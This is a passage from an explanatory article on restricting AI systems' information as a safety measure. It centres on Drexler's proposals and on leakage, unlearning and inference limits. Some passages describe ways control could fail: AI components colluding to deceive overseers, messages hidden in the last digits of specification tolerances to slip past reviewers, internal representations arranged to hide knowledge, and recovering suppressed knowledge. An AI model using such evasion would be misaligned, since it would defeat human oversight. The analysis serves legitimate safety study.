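# Restricting the information AI systems receive, as an assumption in safety arguments

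## What it means to restrict an AI system's information

Restricting the information an AI system receives is one proposed way of making advanced AI safer. Both while the system learns and while it works, developers withhold information that a harmful plan would need, such as facts about particular people or about the computers the system runs on. The argument is that a system cannot act on information it never received. Eric Drexler made the case most fully, in reports of 2015 and 2019 for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

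Whether this argument is a truism depends on what counts as receiving information. An *information input* is anything that reaches a system and can shape its state or output, including training text, reward signals, a user's question, a search result or a note saved from an earlier session. *Withheld information* is information that developers intend a system not to have, though the system may end up with it anyway.

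Suppose a company wants to build a bridge-design assistant that knows nothing about politics, including parties, elections and ministers. The steps the company would have to take, and the claims it could then truthfully make, depend on how the assistant gets its information.

### How a language model gets its information

The assistant would probably have a language model at its core, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. The model stores what it learns in its *weights*, numbers that set the strength of the connections in a network. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, the training algorithm adjusts these numbers when the model makes mistakes. Nobody writes facts into the weights by hand, and opening the file wouldn't show what it contains about a given minister.

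*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage. Developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, producing a base model with broad general information. *Post-training* is the set of later stages that turn the base model into an assistant. Some stages use further examples, and others use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones.

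Post-training also gives a model information. Rewards carry information about the people or programs that grade the model. Developers also increasingly use synthetic text, and in a method called distillation they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". If the bridge company cleans every page of its pretraining text and then distils from a general-purpose teacher, its model will still receive any politics in the teacher's worked examples along with the engineering.

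After training, a model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, and it receives new information through its *context*, the text and other data available to it during a task. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for its Claude models, compares the context to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the text used in training. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for lay readers, puts the context limit for the current flagship models at a million tokens (pieces of words), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

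The user writes only part of a model's context. The product inserts material before the user's first message, and the results of tools such as web search also enter the context. The model's output at each turn determines whether a search runs, so a developer who gives the model a search tool no longer chooses each text it receives.

An AI system can also get information from stored memory. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model can create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions. In the tutorial's example, a user mentions a preference on Tuesday, the model writes a note, and on Thursday the product inserts that note into a new conversation before the user types anything. The system has gained information without any change to its weights. In *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It*, a guide for Syracuse University staff and students, Glennon reports that Anthropic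 gave persistent memory to all Claude users in March 2026, in the form of a running summary rather than saved conversations.

For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. A company could carefully restrict the information that the model inside its bridge assistant receives, then undo that restriction by connecting the finished product to the web.

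### Four places to apply the restriction

Developers can restrict the information an AI system starts with, learns from, receives with each task, and keeps afterwards. This division comes from *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015), which assigns separate controls to initial content, input during learning, and retention, and notes that tasks can also carry information.

What a model learns also depends on where its training starts, which is easy to overlook. A model trained from random weights starts with almost no content, but one made by fine-tuning an existing base model on engineering manuals starts with everything the base model absorbed, including politics, and choosing the manuals carefully does not remove it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most companies would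 be tempted to fine-tune an existing model instead.

The obvious tool for restricting what a system learns from is *data filtering*, which removes chosen material from the training data before training. Drexler's broader term is *knowledge metering*, which means controlling and auditing the information a system gets while it learns. Either way, someone has to decide where a subject begins and ends, and a single document can mix several subjects. For example, building codes name the ministries that issued them, and an inquiry into a collapsed bridge may be half metallurgy and half a dispute over maintenance budgets.

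*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with Spiderman. A developer who deletes only the copyrighted pictures will miss photos of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes, but deleting everything related to spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would also remove a great deal unintentionally. Political information looks, if anything, harder to separate out.

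Filtering the training data cannot remove information that arrives after training, as part of a task. If an engineer tells the assistant that the mayor wants the bridge open before the vote in May, the assistant has information about an election in its context. The company could instead restrict what users can enter, for example by accepting only spans, loads and soil data in a fixed format, but this would make the product less pleasant to use.

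Whether the mayor's vote matters beyond that one bridge depends on what the system keeps afterwards. Under *checkpoint/restart*, every task begins from the same saved state, so nothing learned in one task carries over to the next. A memory file openly breaks this rule. Developers can break it less visibly when they update deployed systems, which they often do by fine-tuning them further and connecting them to databases of recent facts. If the company fine-tunes on old conversations, the May vote can end up in the weights of the next version.

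### Four things it is not

Several other safety measures would also make an assistant seem, to a casual user, to know nothing about politics. The easiest is to leave political material in the training data and train the assistant to decline questions about it. In *Position*, a paper on what to call these methods, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) classify this as behavioural refusal because it changes when a model abstains but not what it has learned. They note that paraphrasing a question or asking it in another language often recovers content that a model had supposedly forgotten.

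The bigger problem for the safety argument is that refusal governs only what an assistant tells people. An assistant that declines to name the transport minister can still use information about that minister when it ranks three designs by their chance of approval.

*Unlearning* goes further and tries to take knowledge out of a model after training. Yoon and colleagues want to keep the word for one exact goal. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the part of it that the model should forget. Training afresh on $D$ without $F$ gives a reference model, or strictly a distribution of reference models, since training involves chance. An unlearning method works, approximately, if

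$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D\setminus F})\big)\ \le\ \tau ,$$

where $\Theta'$ is the model after unlearning, $\Theta_{D\setminus F}$ is the model that never saw $F$, $\mathcal{L}$ stands for the distribution of each, $\mathrm{Dist}$ is some chosen measure of the distance between them, and $\tau$ is the tolerance.

Much of what is called unlearning lowers the probability of particular answers, scrambles the model's internal activity on certain topics, or overwrites one fact with another, without trying to remove the information. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), ranks the possible results from weakest to strongest. At the weakest level, the model merely stops producing the answers under ordinary prompts; at the strongest, it behaves like a model that never had the data. The survey finds that many existing methods suppress the expression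 of information rather than remove it. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which a little extra training, or just storing the weights at lower numerical precision, brought the missing information back.

Data filtering produces the reference model directly. Nothing has to be removed after training, which is presumably why *DETER* (2026) describes filtering as substantially more durable than unlearning against someone who later retrains the model on the missing subject.

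The other two contrasts come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* classifies ways to limit what an advanced AI can do. In his summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher describes an AI as a sensor, a processor and an actuator. *Boxing* restricts the AI's interaction with the outside world. Developers might lock it in a sealed container without robot arms or, in the extreme case, let it answer only "yes" or "no" over a teletype. *Stunting* limits the system itself through slow hardware, little memory or a cap on the data it can process. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, also classes limits on information as stunting.

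Danaher remarks that limiting an AI system's data seems to overlap with the kind of boxing that controls information flows. For example, unplugging the bridge assistant's network cable stops it from both sending email and reading the news. But a system can be restricted in one way and not the other. An assistant that learned from the whole web but now runs on an isolated computer, where it can output only drawings, is well boxed but knows plenty about politics. If an assistant is instead trained only on engineering and given an email account, it knows little about politics but is poorly boxed.

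The term "stunting" does not distinguish a system's ability to learn from its knowledge of particular subjects, and the information argument depends on that distinction. A company could stunt a system by making it weaker, but a small model trained on everything would design poor bridges and could still name the winner of the last election. Drexler instead wants a system that may design bridges better than any human engineer but has no information about politics. When the Future of Humanity Institute announced his 2015 report, it described this approach as separating learning capacity from domain knowledge.

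The separation bears on a dilemma that Danaher attributes to Bostrom. A system that developers limit too much is just more dumb software, but it will overcome the limits if they are too weak. Withholding a subject could in principle avoid the dilemma, but only if the system doesn't need that subject for its job and can't infer it from the material it does need. Bostrom doubted that developers could count on the system being unable to infer it.

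### Three strengths of the claim

Now suppose the company has done its filtering and announces that the assistant knows nothing of politics. It could mean any of the following:

1. The developers did not show the assistant a certain body of text.
2. The assistant does not hold the information in that text.
3. The assistant could not obtain that information.

The claim that developers did not show an AI system a particular text is about the files used in training, so an auditor with access to the training data can check it. As Bogen and colleagues note, if training included no data from a given web domain, data from that domain cannot have affected the weights.

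The assistant may still hold information that its developers withheld, because other texts can contain the same information implicitly. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a telephone number, which a model may still produce from the patterns in other numbers after a developer deletes every record of it. The training data for CommonCanvas, an image model, contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but the model could generate the character on request because Mickey also appeared in people's personal photographs. These are examples of *leakage*, in which withheld information reaches a model by a route that the developers overlooked or failed to close. In the bridge assistant's library, the route might be the signatures on building codes or the public inquiries.

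It is also hard to test what information a model holds. The natural test is to ask it questions about politics, but a model that fails to answer may lack the information or may only have stopped expressing it. "Politics" is also not a definite set of facts. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital. A company that claims its assistant has no information about politics needs to answer many questions of that kind.

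The claim that the assistant could not obtain the information covers more than what is in its weights. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model retrained without any records of one particular person. A user types in that person's address and a few demographic details, and the model combines them with what it learned from similar people to produce a statement about the person's health, even though none of the person's records were in the training data. The bridge assistant is even more exposed, since an engineer need only paste in a newspaper article. To support this strongest claim, the company would have to account for the information that users, the search tool and the memory files could supply, and for whatever a capable system can work out from engineering data alone.

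Drexler's argument depends on the strongest claim, because a system that learns a fact partway through a task can act on it. Developers can most easily document the weakest claim, which is about what they put in the training set. The following sections examine the steps needed to get from the weakest claim to the strongest.

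## Drexler's argument that absent information cannot be used

In the 2015 report, Drexler deliberately assumes a bad situation. In this scenario, AI systems can design better AI systems, quickly and with no clear stopping point, and people cannot understand what these systems contain or how they work. Commercial and other pressures ensure that people will use them widely anyway. Nobody has a full solution to the problem of controlling a superintelligent agent, which Bostrom had described in 2014. Such an agent far outperforms humans and pursues goals in the world.

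Drexler proposes interim measures for that period. They could give researchers more time and developers practical experience, and they might let people use very capable AI on the control problem itself. He assumes that the ability to improve AI arrives before dangerous agency does, or that developers can return to an early saved version and develop it differently. Either way, developers would apply the measures to a system that isn't working against them. Much of the 2015 proposal depends on this large assumption.

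### Five techniques

*Intelligence distillation* produces a system that can learn almost anything but contains almost nothing. Teacher-and-student distillation, described earlier, passes content on, whereas Drexler wants to leave it behind. He describes AI improvement as an operation with three arguments:

$$\mathrm{Improve}(\text{base AI},\ \text{object AI},\ \text{metric})\ \rightarrow\ \text{new AI}$$

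The base AI rewrites the object AI to improve it according to a metric. If the metric measures performance, the result is a smarter system. Drexler instead uses *minimum description length* (MDL), roughly the fewest bits that specify a system, and requires that the new AI still pass a broad set of tests after suitable teaching. Facts about the world take up bits and can be taught later, so compression should remove them.

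Drexler's main example is vocabulary. Infants start without any words and still learn to speak, so a general learner doesn't need a dictionary. It couldn't guess one either, because pure reasoning gives no grounds for favouring English over Klingon or Chicomuceltec, an extinct Mayan language. Most of biology is contingent in the same way, and so is chemistry, which depends on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron. Drexler presumes that a distilled learner has to keep only content from mathematics, logic, statistics and similar formal subjects.

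One objection is that an opaque starting system might hide a plan inside the structures it uses for learning. Drexler replies that the AI doing the distilling would presumably build new, compact structures with the same function, so developers could discard needless complexity without understanding it. This is plausible if that AI has no plan of its own to preserve, so his argument also requires that developers be able to return to an early saved version.

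*Knowledge metering* controls what the learner receives next. Because the learner starts nearly empty, a complete record of its teaching material is also a complete record of where its knowledge came from. An auditor can inspect that record even if nobody can interpret the resulting network. Drexler thinks developers could teach tightly focused specialists, such as a designer of hypersonic aircraft, while leaving out language, politics and geophysics. He expects this to take some care but not always to be difficult.

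Drexler concedes that some tasks carry hints about seemingly unrelated parts of the world. *Checkpoint/restart* stops a system from collecting these hints over many tasks. He also offers a looser policy, in which the system keeps only finished products, such as theorems or circuit designs, in a standard compact form.

*Focused curricula* turn copies of the learner into narrow specialists, such as a theorem prover or a computer architect. Developers can then distil a specialist a second time to remove whatever its job doesn't require, which can include its ability to learn. They can also fix its interface so that it receives tasks and returns results only in set forms, such as mathematical expressions or physical specifications.

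Because a narrow specialist solves only part of most problems, the last technique, *modular composition*, links specialists into a larger system, much as an engineering firm does with its staff. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) repeated the list and distinguished more clearly between distillation, which limits how much information a system holds, and metering, which limits what that information is about. He also added optimisation as a constraint, arguing that a system under pressure to do one job with few resources has little capacity for anything else.

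In 2015 Drexler could fairly say that machine learning already kept learning ability separate from content, since developers combined a compact specification with gigabytes of data. But much of a language model's ability to pick up a new task from instructions comes from the same broad pretraining that teaches it about politics. Drexler foresaw that learning ability and content might become entangled and proposed distillation to separate them, so for language models his approach would rely most on distillation.

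### The engineering system

Drexler's worked example is a system that discusses requirements with its users, produces and tests designs, explains them, and remembers useful discoveries. If the bridge company used such a system, its engineer could type, as before, that the mayor wants the bridge open before the vote in May.

The sentence goes to a "chat-and-sketch bot", the part that talks with people. Developers give it the vocabulary and diagrams of one engineering field, and the user's language and preference settings. It has no role in the design work. It outputs annotated diagrams, tables of performance criteria and the like.

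A *specification generator* receives the diagrams and tables but not the conversation, and produces a formal description of the task in essentially physical terms. The mayor's wish, for example, would become a limit on construction time. An *explanation generator* turns physical descriptions into a form that the bot can present to the engineer. It might report that two requirements conflict or that no design could meet a particular requirement.

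The *design generators* receive the physical specification, which covers spans, loads, materials and a deadline but nothing about who wants the bridge or why. They can draw on a catalogue of earlier designs. *Design evaluators* receive the candidate designs and score them against physical constraints and performance criteria. They can also send a design to outside specialists in physical simulation, which need only the design and the relevant physics.

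The evaluators sometimes pass a design to a *curator*, which stores it in the catalogue if it is new enough and performs well enough. The catalogue gives the system a narrow long-term memory. Drexler suggests storing designs in a standard, compressed form, which reduces the information they carry and usually makes them easier to reuse. The system can then get better at designing bridges over the years without accumulating information about mayors.

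Drexler mostly describes what each part handles, and what each part lacks follows from the division of labour. Some political information still gets through, because the deadline is part of the physical task. One deadline in early May reveals very little, but a catalogue of several thousand designs might reveal a good deal about electoral calendars if the entries kept their dates and locations. It therefore matters what each entry includes.

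The 2019 report describes a similar system that receives a wider range of information. The conversation can include gestures and references to previous designs, experience with finished products informs later ones, and models that predict human approval help rule out designs that people would reject. Drexler defends this version mainly by arguing that each part has a bounded job and would waste resources by doing anything else, and he relies less than before on the system's ignorance.

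### Six premises

Drexler's general argument, in sections 9.3 and 9.4 of the 2019 report, supports the conclusion that limiting a system's information limits its capabilities. A safety argument requires the stronger conclusion that the system can do its useful job but cannot carry out a harmful plan. The notes in brackets mark which premises Drexler states and which the stronger conclusion requires.

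1. Information that is absent from a system's inputs, in training and in use, is absent from its state and outputs. (Stated; needed.)
2. Inference extends the information a system receives, but only within limits. (Stated; needed in a stronger form, that the withheld information lies beyond those limits.)
3. A system cannot perform a task that requires absent information. (Stated; needed.)
4. Because digital systems have separate memory, developers can keep the performance of a task apart from cumulative learning. (Stated; needed for a system that performs many tasks.)
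5. Developers can in fact control the inputs. (Assumed in section 20 of the same report; needed.)
6. A harmful plan requires the withheld information, and the useful task does not. (Not stated in general form; needed.)

Drexler seems to call information "absent" only if it neither appears in the inputs nor follows from them, since he immediately goes on to discuss inference. If he does mean this, premise 1 is close to a truism, which information theory can state exactly, and the hard question is how much a system can infer from its inputs. The premise would be false if "absent" meant only that no input states the information explicitly, because a system that receives axioms can output a theorem nobody has written down.

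Drexler gives the example that no system could infer a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics that includes no language. This is surely right, but it is close to the easiest case for his argument. The bridge assistant has a library of building codes and accident inquiries, written in English by people with jobs and superiors, and it is much less obvious what a capable system could work out from those.

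Premise 1 also covers a system's inputs but omits what the system contains at the start. The 2015 report addresses this omission with distillation, which provides a blank start. A company that fine-tunes an existing base model does not have a blank start, and may have no record of what information the base model received.

The claim that absent information cannot be used also holds for trial and error. A system could open a combination lock by trying every combination, but to stop at the right one it needs feedback on whether the lock has opened, and that feedback is an information input. Developers therefore have to control feedback as well as documents.

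Drexler illustrates how learning can be separated from performance by describing a human expert who cannot form long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect. The expert could still produce brilliant solutions, and we would still call the expert intelligent. In AI, he writes, this separation is standard practice, since each released version can be a fixed piece of software. If resets are reliable, the separation also greatly reduces what developers have to consider, from everything the system has received across all its tasks to the training material plus one task at a time.

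Drexler says least about whether developers can control the inputs. He assumes that they can, "as a consequence of the nature of digital systems", while setting up a different argument about whether several superintelligent systems would collude to deceive people. Because the systems are digital, developers can decide which files go in, but they can do so without knowing what a file is evidence for, as with the signatures on the bridge company's building codes. They can control which subjects a system learns about only if somebody can judge what the files imply, and that depends on the limits of inference.

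In 2015, Drexler comes closest to arguing that harm requires the withheld information. He argues that a plan that is both specific and directed at the outside world must contain a lot of contingent information, which a general learner does not need. In 2019 he adds that compressing such a learner would remove geography, history, biology and nearly all other world knowledge, and with it any plausible basis for a problematic plan.

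Both passages are about the learner before anyone has taught it a profession. A bridge designer needs contingent facts about steel, soil, traffic and construction firms. Drexler has no general answer to whether those facts could be enough for some harmful plan, and the question is separate for each profession. The argument also doesn't cover harm from ordinary error, since a system with no information about politics can still design a bridge that collapses. Drexler would probably accept this, because he defines safe use of his engineering systems narrowly, as use without a substantial risk of problems from strong AI agency.

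### Why nobody has to look inside

Drexler thinks it unwise to count on people learning to read what a network contains. His argument doesn't require them to, because he reasons from a system's inputs to its outputs. If nothing the bridge assistant has received states or implies the transport minister's name, the network doesn't contain the name, even if it stores its contents in a code no researcher could ever crack.

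Restriction has an advantage over trained refusal and most unlearning methods because developers can check it by examining the training material and the channels into the system. The other methods require developers to test the system's behaviour or examine its weights. But evidence for restriction has to cover all the training material and every channel. A single overlooked document can invalidate the claim that the information is absent, and the system's ordinary outputs may never reveal that the document was there.

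Drexler suggests testing whether a network holds a particular kind of information by training a second network to extract it from the first network's internal representations. Success shows that the information is present, and failure suggests that it probably isn't. He restricts the method to representations that are not "adversarially opaque", meaning that nothing has arranged them to hide their contents. Failure to extract the information would therefore be weak evidence of its absence in the cases that worry people most, where the representations may have been arranged to hide it.

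The reasoning from inputs also applies to systems with many components. Drexler notes that a component cannot pass on information it does not have, however the components encode their messages. The design evaluators in the engineering system, for example, get information from their own training, the design generators and the simulation specialists. If none of these sources contains anything about the mayor, the evaluators cannot learn about the mayor from them, even if the components have developed a private code that no human can read.

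But the guarantee holds only for information that every connected component lacks, and the chat-and-sketch bot has the engineer's sentence about the vote. A specification for a bridge contains thousands of numbers. If the parts that deal with users encoded a message in the last digits of some tolerances, a reviewer checking for political words would miss it. Drexler's remark about encoding therefore applies to leaks as well, since a component that has information can pass it on in a form that nobody recognises. Developers would need to limit how much information a specification can carry beyond the engineering.

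### The limits Drexler sets

Drexler acknowledges that the argument has limits. He writes in 2015 that developers judging a metering policy must consider what a system could infer as well as what they gave it directly. The bounds on inference are sometimes clear, but for samples of informal knowledge about the world, its extent "may be extraordinarily hard to judge". A list of theorems is probably an easy case and an office's email archive a hard one. Most commercially useful training material is closer to the email archive.

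Drexler addresses the worst case in a footnote to the 2019 report. Some people expect a superintelligent system to infer extensive knowledge of the world from minimal information, infer that other such systems exist, and collude with them. Drexler grants the premise for the sake of argument, but answers that systems this capable would also infer the existence of systems unlike themselves, including adversarial judges and competitors, and would correctly conclude that colluding to deceive people was risky or infeasible.

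That may be a good reply about collusion, but it doesn't defend the information argument. If a system can reconstruct most of the world from a little information, withholding a subject doesn't help much, and safety has to come from the arrangement of competing systems. Drexler lists a lack of common knowledge about the systems' circumstances among the conditions that disrupt collusion, so this ability would weaken that part of his answer too.

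His other main worry is that somebody could combine specialists into a system whose capabilities are effectively unconstrained. For this reason, he writes, the five techniques "cannot ensure safety" in themselves. Under the information argument, restricting each part separately is not enough, because the assembled system can use everything that any part contains. For example, one component might have detailed information about public officials but be unable to plan, while another might be able to plan but have no information about officials. Connecting them removes both restrictions without adding any outside information.

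Drexler adds that even a system built to the engineering template could be dangerous, because circuit design and strategic planning are both ways of matching means to ends, and they lie on a continuum with no obvious point where engineering stops and strategy begins. The same kind of system might plan the maintenance of one bridge, which is engineering, and a country's transport network for forty years, which involves regional politics, budgets and military logistics.

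Drexler also asks which of his measures fail independently, so that their protection multiplies, and which share a weakness. He leaves the question open, but knowledge metering and focused curricula seem to share one, since both rely on someone's judgement about what the teaching material implies. If that judgement is wrong, both will probably fail. Checkpoint/restart protects against a different failure, the build-up of information across tasks, and can work even if the curriculum was badly chosen.

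In 2019 Drexler declined to call any particular control measure necessary or sufficient. He expected the AI community to decide which ones to use as it gained experience, and he expected competing developers to build powerful AI outside any single "box".

### Jobs that need broad knowledge

For some jobs, useful information cannot be separated from dangerous information at all. A system that translates newspapers, for example, needs information about politics. Drexler discusses machine translation in section 21 of the 2019 report. A translator working at a high human level has to deal with sports, jokes, technical subjects, cultural references and people's motives, so developers will want to include more and more knowledge of the world.

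Drexler argues that a system with broad knowledge can still be safe if its task is bounded. A translation system takes in text and returns text, and its training rewards only good translation. He points to Google's neural translation systems, which learned from tens of millions of sentence pairs of general text without becoming agents in any usual sense. He thinks similar knowledge would be threatening if autonomous corporations applied it to unconstrained profit maximisation.

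The example shows that safety doesn't always require restricting information. It is less clear how far this generalises, and Drexler calls the range of tasks for which it holds an open question. The systems he had in mind could do little besides translate. A modern chat model also takes in and returns text, but that text may be working software or an instruction to another program. To limit what such a model can do, developers have to restrict what happens to its output, because limiting it to text tasks does very little.

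Broad knowledge also has a safety use in Drexler's scheme. He proposes training models on news, history, fiction, legal codes, court records and sitcoms to predict whether people would approve of an action. An AI planner could consult such a model before acting. Developers who also wanted the planner to lack information about people would have to keep it separate from the approval model, and even then each verdict would give the planner some of that information.

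### After language models

Drexler has kept the assumption about inputs since language models became the main form of AI. His January 2025 essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, revises his 2019 argument about collusion but keeps almost the same sentence about controlling inputs during development and use. The revision adds limits on communication to the conditions that make collusion harder. Drexler wants information to flow between components only through a few carefully designed channels.

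Two of the practical design choices the essay lists follow directly from the information argument. Drexler writes that developers naturally apply fixed models to a series of problems, so that each decision is made without any history. He writes that they also naturally train different systems on different, task-relevant information, often leaving out general circumstances. Companies do release language models in roughly the first way, at least in that the weights are fixed. The claim about training fits current practice much less well, because companies usually pretrain a single model on very broad text and specialise it afterwards. Systems built on the same base model share most of their information, including a great deal about general circumstances.

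In a later synthesis of his essays, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler again separates learning from performance. A frozen model does its work without modifying itself, and developers can filter and audit what AI systems learn. He also expects knowledge to move out of model weights into explicit stores that people can update. He had covered this subject in a March 2025 essay on "large knowledge models" in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*.

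If that happens, knowledge metering could become easier. A company could give its bridge assistant a store with no political records, and an auditor could search the store directly instead of questioning the model. The restriction would also be easier to undo, since somebody could connect the same model to a different store in an afternoon. And the model would still need a lot of general knowledge in its weights to read the records.

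More significantly, Drexler has changed what he relies on for safety. His recent essays describe an arrangement like a well-run institution, in which competing AI systems propose plans, people choose among them with AI advice, specialised systems carry out limited tasks, and others monitor the results. He argues that this arrangement can be trustworthy even if no single component is. Withholding information is one of several safeguards, and still helps to keep the components different from one another and make coordination harder.

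Some of the jobs Drexler now proposes for AI would be impossible under the original restriction. In the 2025 essay, he wants very capable AI systems to search simulated war games for military strategies that would cause destruction and gain power, while competing systems look for ways to defeat those strategies. Developers cannot ask a system to produce harmful plans and also withhold the information those plans require. They would have to rely on the simulator's isolation and on the competing systems.

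## What a system can infer from the information it does receive

Drexler's first two premises are that absent information stays absent, and that inference extends a system's information only within limits. Information theory makes the first premise exact but is much less useful for finding the limits in the second. Most of the disagreement is about what those limits are.

### The data processing inequality

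Suppose the bridge company wants its assistant to have no information about who the transport minister is, and that any of sixteen politicians is equally likely to hold the job. Call the right answer $W$. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Four such questions single out one politician in sixteen, so the uncertainty about the minister, or *entropy*, written $H(W)$, is four bits. The *mutual information* between $W$ and some data $D$ is the average amount by which the data reduce that uncertainty:

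$$I(W;D)=H(W)-H(W\mid D)$$

Now let $D$ be everything the assistant receives, and let $M$ be the resulting model. If facts about the minister can reach $M$ only through $D$, then

$$I(W;M)\ \le\ I(W;D).$$

This is the data processing inequality, which means that a model of any size or design holds no more information about the minister than its inputs did. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a guarantee that computing on data cannot increase the data's mutual information with anything else. If $I(W;D)$ is zero, even a superintelligent system will name the right minister only one time in sixteen.

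So premise 1 is true, as long as $D$ includes everything. The random numbers that set a network's initial weights don't matter, because they have nothing to do with the minister. A score from a human grader who knows the minister might matter, so it belongs in $D$ along with the documents.

The premise is also weak, because the inequality is about mutual information, and developers can delete texts without removing it. $I(W;D)$ is zero only if the remaining library would have been equally likely whoever the minister was. Deleting every page that names the minister falls far short of this. An accident inquiry might mention that the minister represents a northern constituency, which could cut sixteen candidates to four. A foreword that refers to the minister as "she" might halve that number.

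Deletion can even supply a clue. If a filter removes the minister's name from a list of all sixteen politicians, a system that has the full list from another document can work out who is missing.

Some leaks are too small to matter. A clue that provides a tenth of a bit would barely improve a guess among sixteen people. But the company can't tell how much its library reveals by searching for the minister's name and finding nothing, and an audit of the training files is roughly that kind of search.

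### Names, theorems and ciphers

The minister's name is a *contingent* fact, meaning that it could have been otherwise, so a system can't work it out by reasoning alone. The unknown vocabulary in Drexler's example is also contingent.

A mathematical fact, by contrast, has only one possible value. The thousandth prime number is 7,919 whoever wins the election, so its entropy is zero and the inequality becomes $0 \le 0$, which places no limit on who can work it out. Developers cannot withhold such a fact from a system that has the axioms. They can only rely on the system not computing it, and that becomes less safe as systems improve. Pierre de Fermat stated his Last Theorem in about 1637, and Andrew Wiles completed the first proof in 1994. In between, mathematicians lacked the reasoning needed to prove it, rather than information about the world.

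*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) treats what a system can learn through computation as a gap in classical information theory. Its example is AlphaZero, which learned board games from only the rules and its own play. Because the rules and the learning algorithm are both short, AlphaZero learned almost nothing by Shannon's measure, or by the related measure that counts the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Yet it plays better than any human, and its weights are large. Withholding every book on chess openings would not have stopped AlphaZero from learning openings, because it could work them out by playing.

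Finzi and colleagues propose a different quantity, *epiplexity*, for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Computation can increase epiplexity. For example, Conway's Game of Life runs on a few simple rules about cells on a grid. Running it produces moving shapes that the rules don't describe, and an observer who cannot simulate every cell does better by learning these shapes and how they behave.

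Limited computing power matters for contingent facts too. Xu and colleagues consider a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computing power would decrypt them, but nobody can use that information until somebody breaks the cipher. To capture this, they fix a set $\mathcal V$ of predictors that the observer is able to use and define

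$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

The first term is the smallest average error, measured in surprise, that any predictor in $\mathcal V$ can achieve on $Y$ without seeing $X$, and the second is the smallest with $X$. The difference is the usable information. If $\mathcal V$ includes every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ includes only programs that read plain language, decrypting a message can raise its usable information from almost none to plenty, so the data processing inequality fails for usable information.

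Much of the knowledge that worries people is partly contingent and partly derivable. The drawings of a particular bridge are contingent, and a system that has never received them cannot reconstruct them. Once it has them, it can use mechanics to work out which single beam would bring the bridge down if it failed, so a company cannot withhold that fact from an assistant whose job is to check the bridge. Drexler was right to class chemistry as contingent, but in principle a system could calculate much of it from a short list of measured constants.

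### Locating an unnamed city

A system can also infer some contingent facts from others, sometimes with little data. For example, it might be able to identify an unnamed city from only its distances to several known cities, each accurate to within 10 km.

The Earth's surface covers about 510 million square kilometres. If the unnamed city is 1,000 km from the first known city, it lies in a ring 20 km wide, with an area of roughly

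$$2\pi\times 1000\times 20\ \approx\ 126{,}000\ \text{km}^2$$

on a flat map and slightly less on a globe. One number has cut the possible area by a factor of about 4,000, which is 12 bits. The distance to a second known city gives another ring, and the two usually cross in two small patches. If they cross at right angles, each patch covers about 400 square kilometres, and the system has gained about 7 more bits. A third distance normally rules out one of the patches. (It fails to do so if the three known cities lie on one great circle, because the patches are then mirror images of each other.) Three numbers, worth about 20 bits, have narrowed the whole planet to an area the size of a large city.

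Those numbers identify a place, but the system still needs a map to connect that place to the word "Paris". If no document linked that word to a location, the system could not infer it even from a million distances. Background knowledge also reduces the evidence a system needs. Picking one city from a thousand takes only about 10 bits, so a system with a list of the world's thousand largest cities might have a handful of candidates left after learning the first distance.

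The difficulty with premise 2 is that what a system can infer from a file depends on everything else the system has received, so nobody can judge a file's safety by reading that file alone.

### Experiments on language models

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran nearly the same exercise on language models to test whether a model could recover censored knowledge from hints scattered across its training data. This is a form of *out-of-context reasoning*, in which a model draws a conclusion from facts that are in its training data but not in its prompt. They introduced the inductive version, where no single training document implies the answer.

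In the Locations task, researchers gave five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) code names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short examples, each of which gave the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't pick up the answer from a neighbour. The researchers also added random errors of up to 200 km to the distances and rounded them to the nearest hundred.

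After training, GPT-3.5 was asked directly which city the code stood for, with no distances in the prompt and no room to reason in writing. Averaged over ten training runs, it named the right city 56% of the time. It also gave a 57% probability to the correct local food when the four wrong options came from nearby countries, compared with 20% for random guessing. To answer the food question, the model had to combine the inferred location with facts about food from its original training.

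A model might say "Paris" often just because Paris is famous. The researchers therefore measured how often it gave each answer when they asked about the other codes, and compared multiple-choice results with those of the untrained model. The fine-tuned models consistently beat these baselines. The other tasks used the same general design:

| Task | Training examples | Hidden fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
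| Coins | Single coin flips | Whether a coin lands on its favoured side 70% or 80% of the time | Models favoured "80%" in both cases, but more strongly when it was true. This difference correctly sorted 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models |
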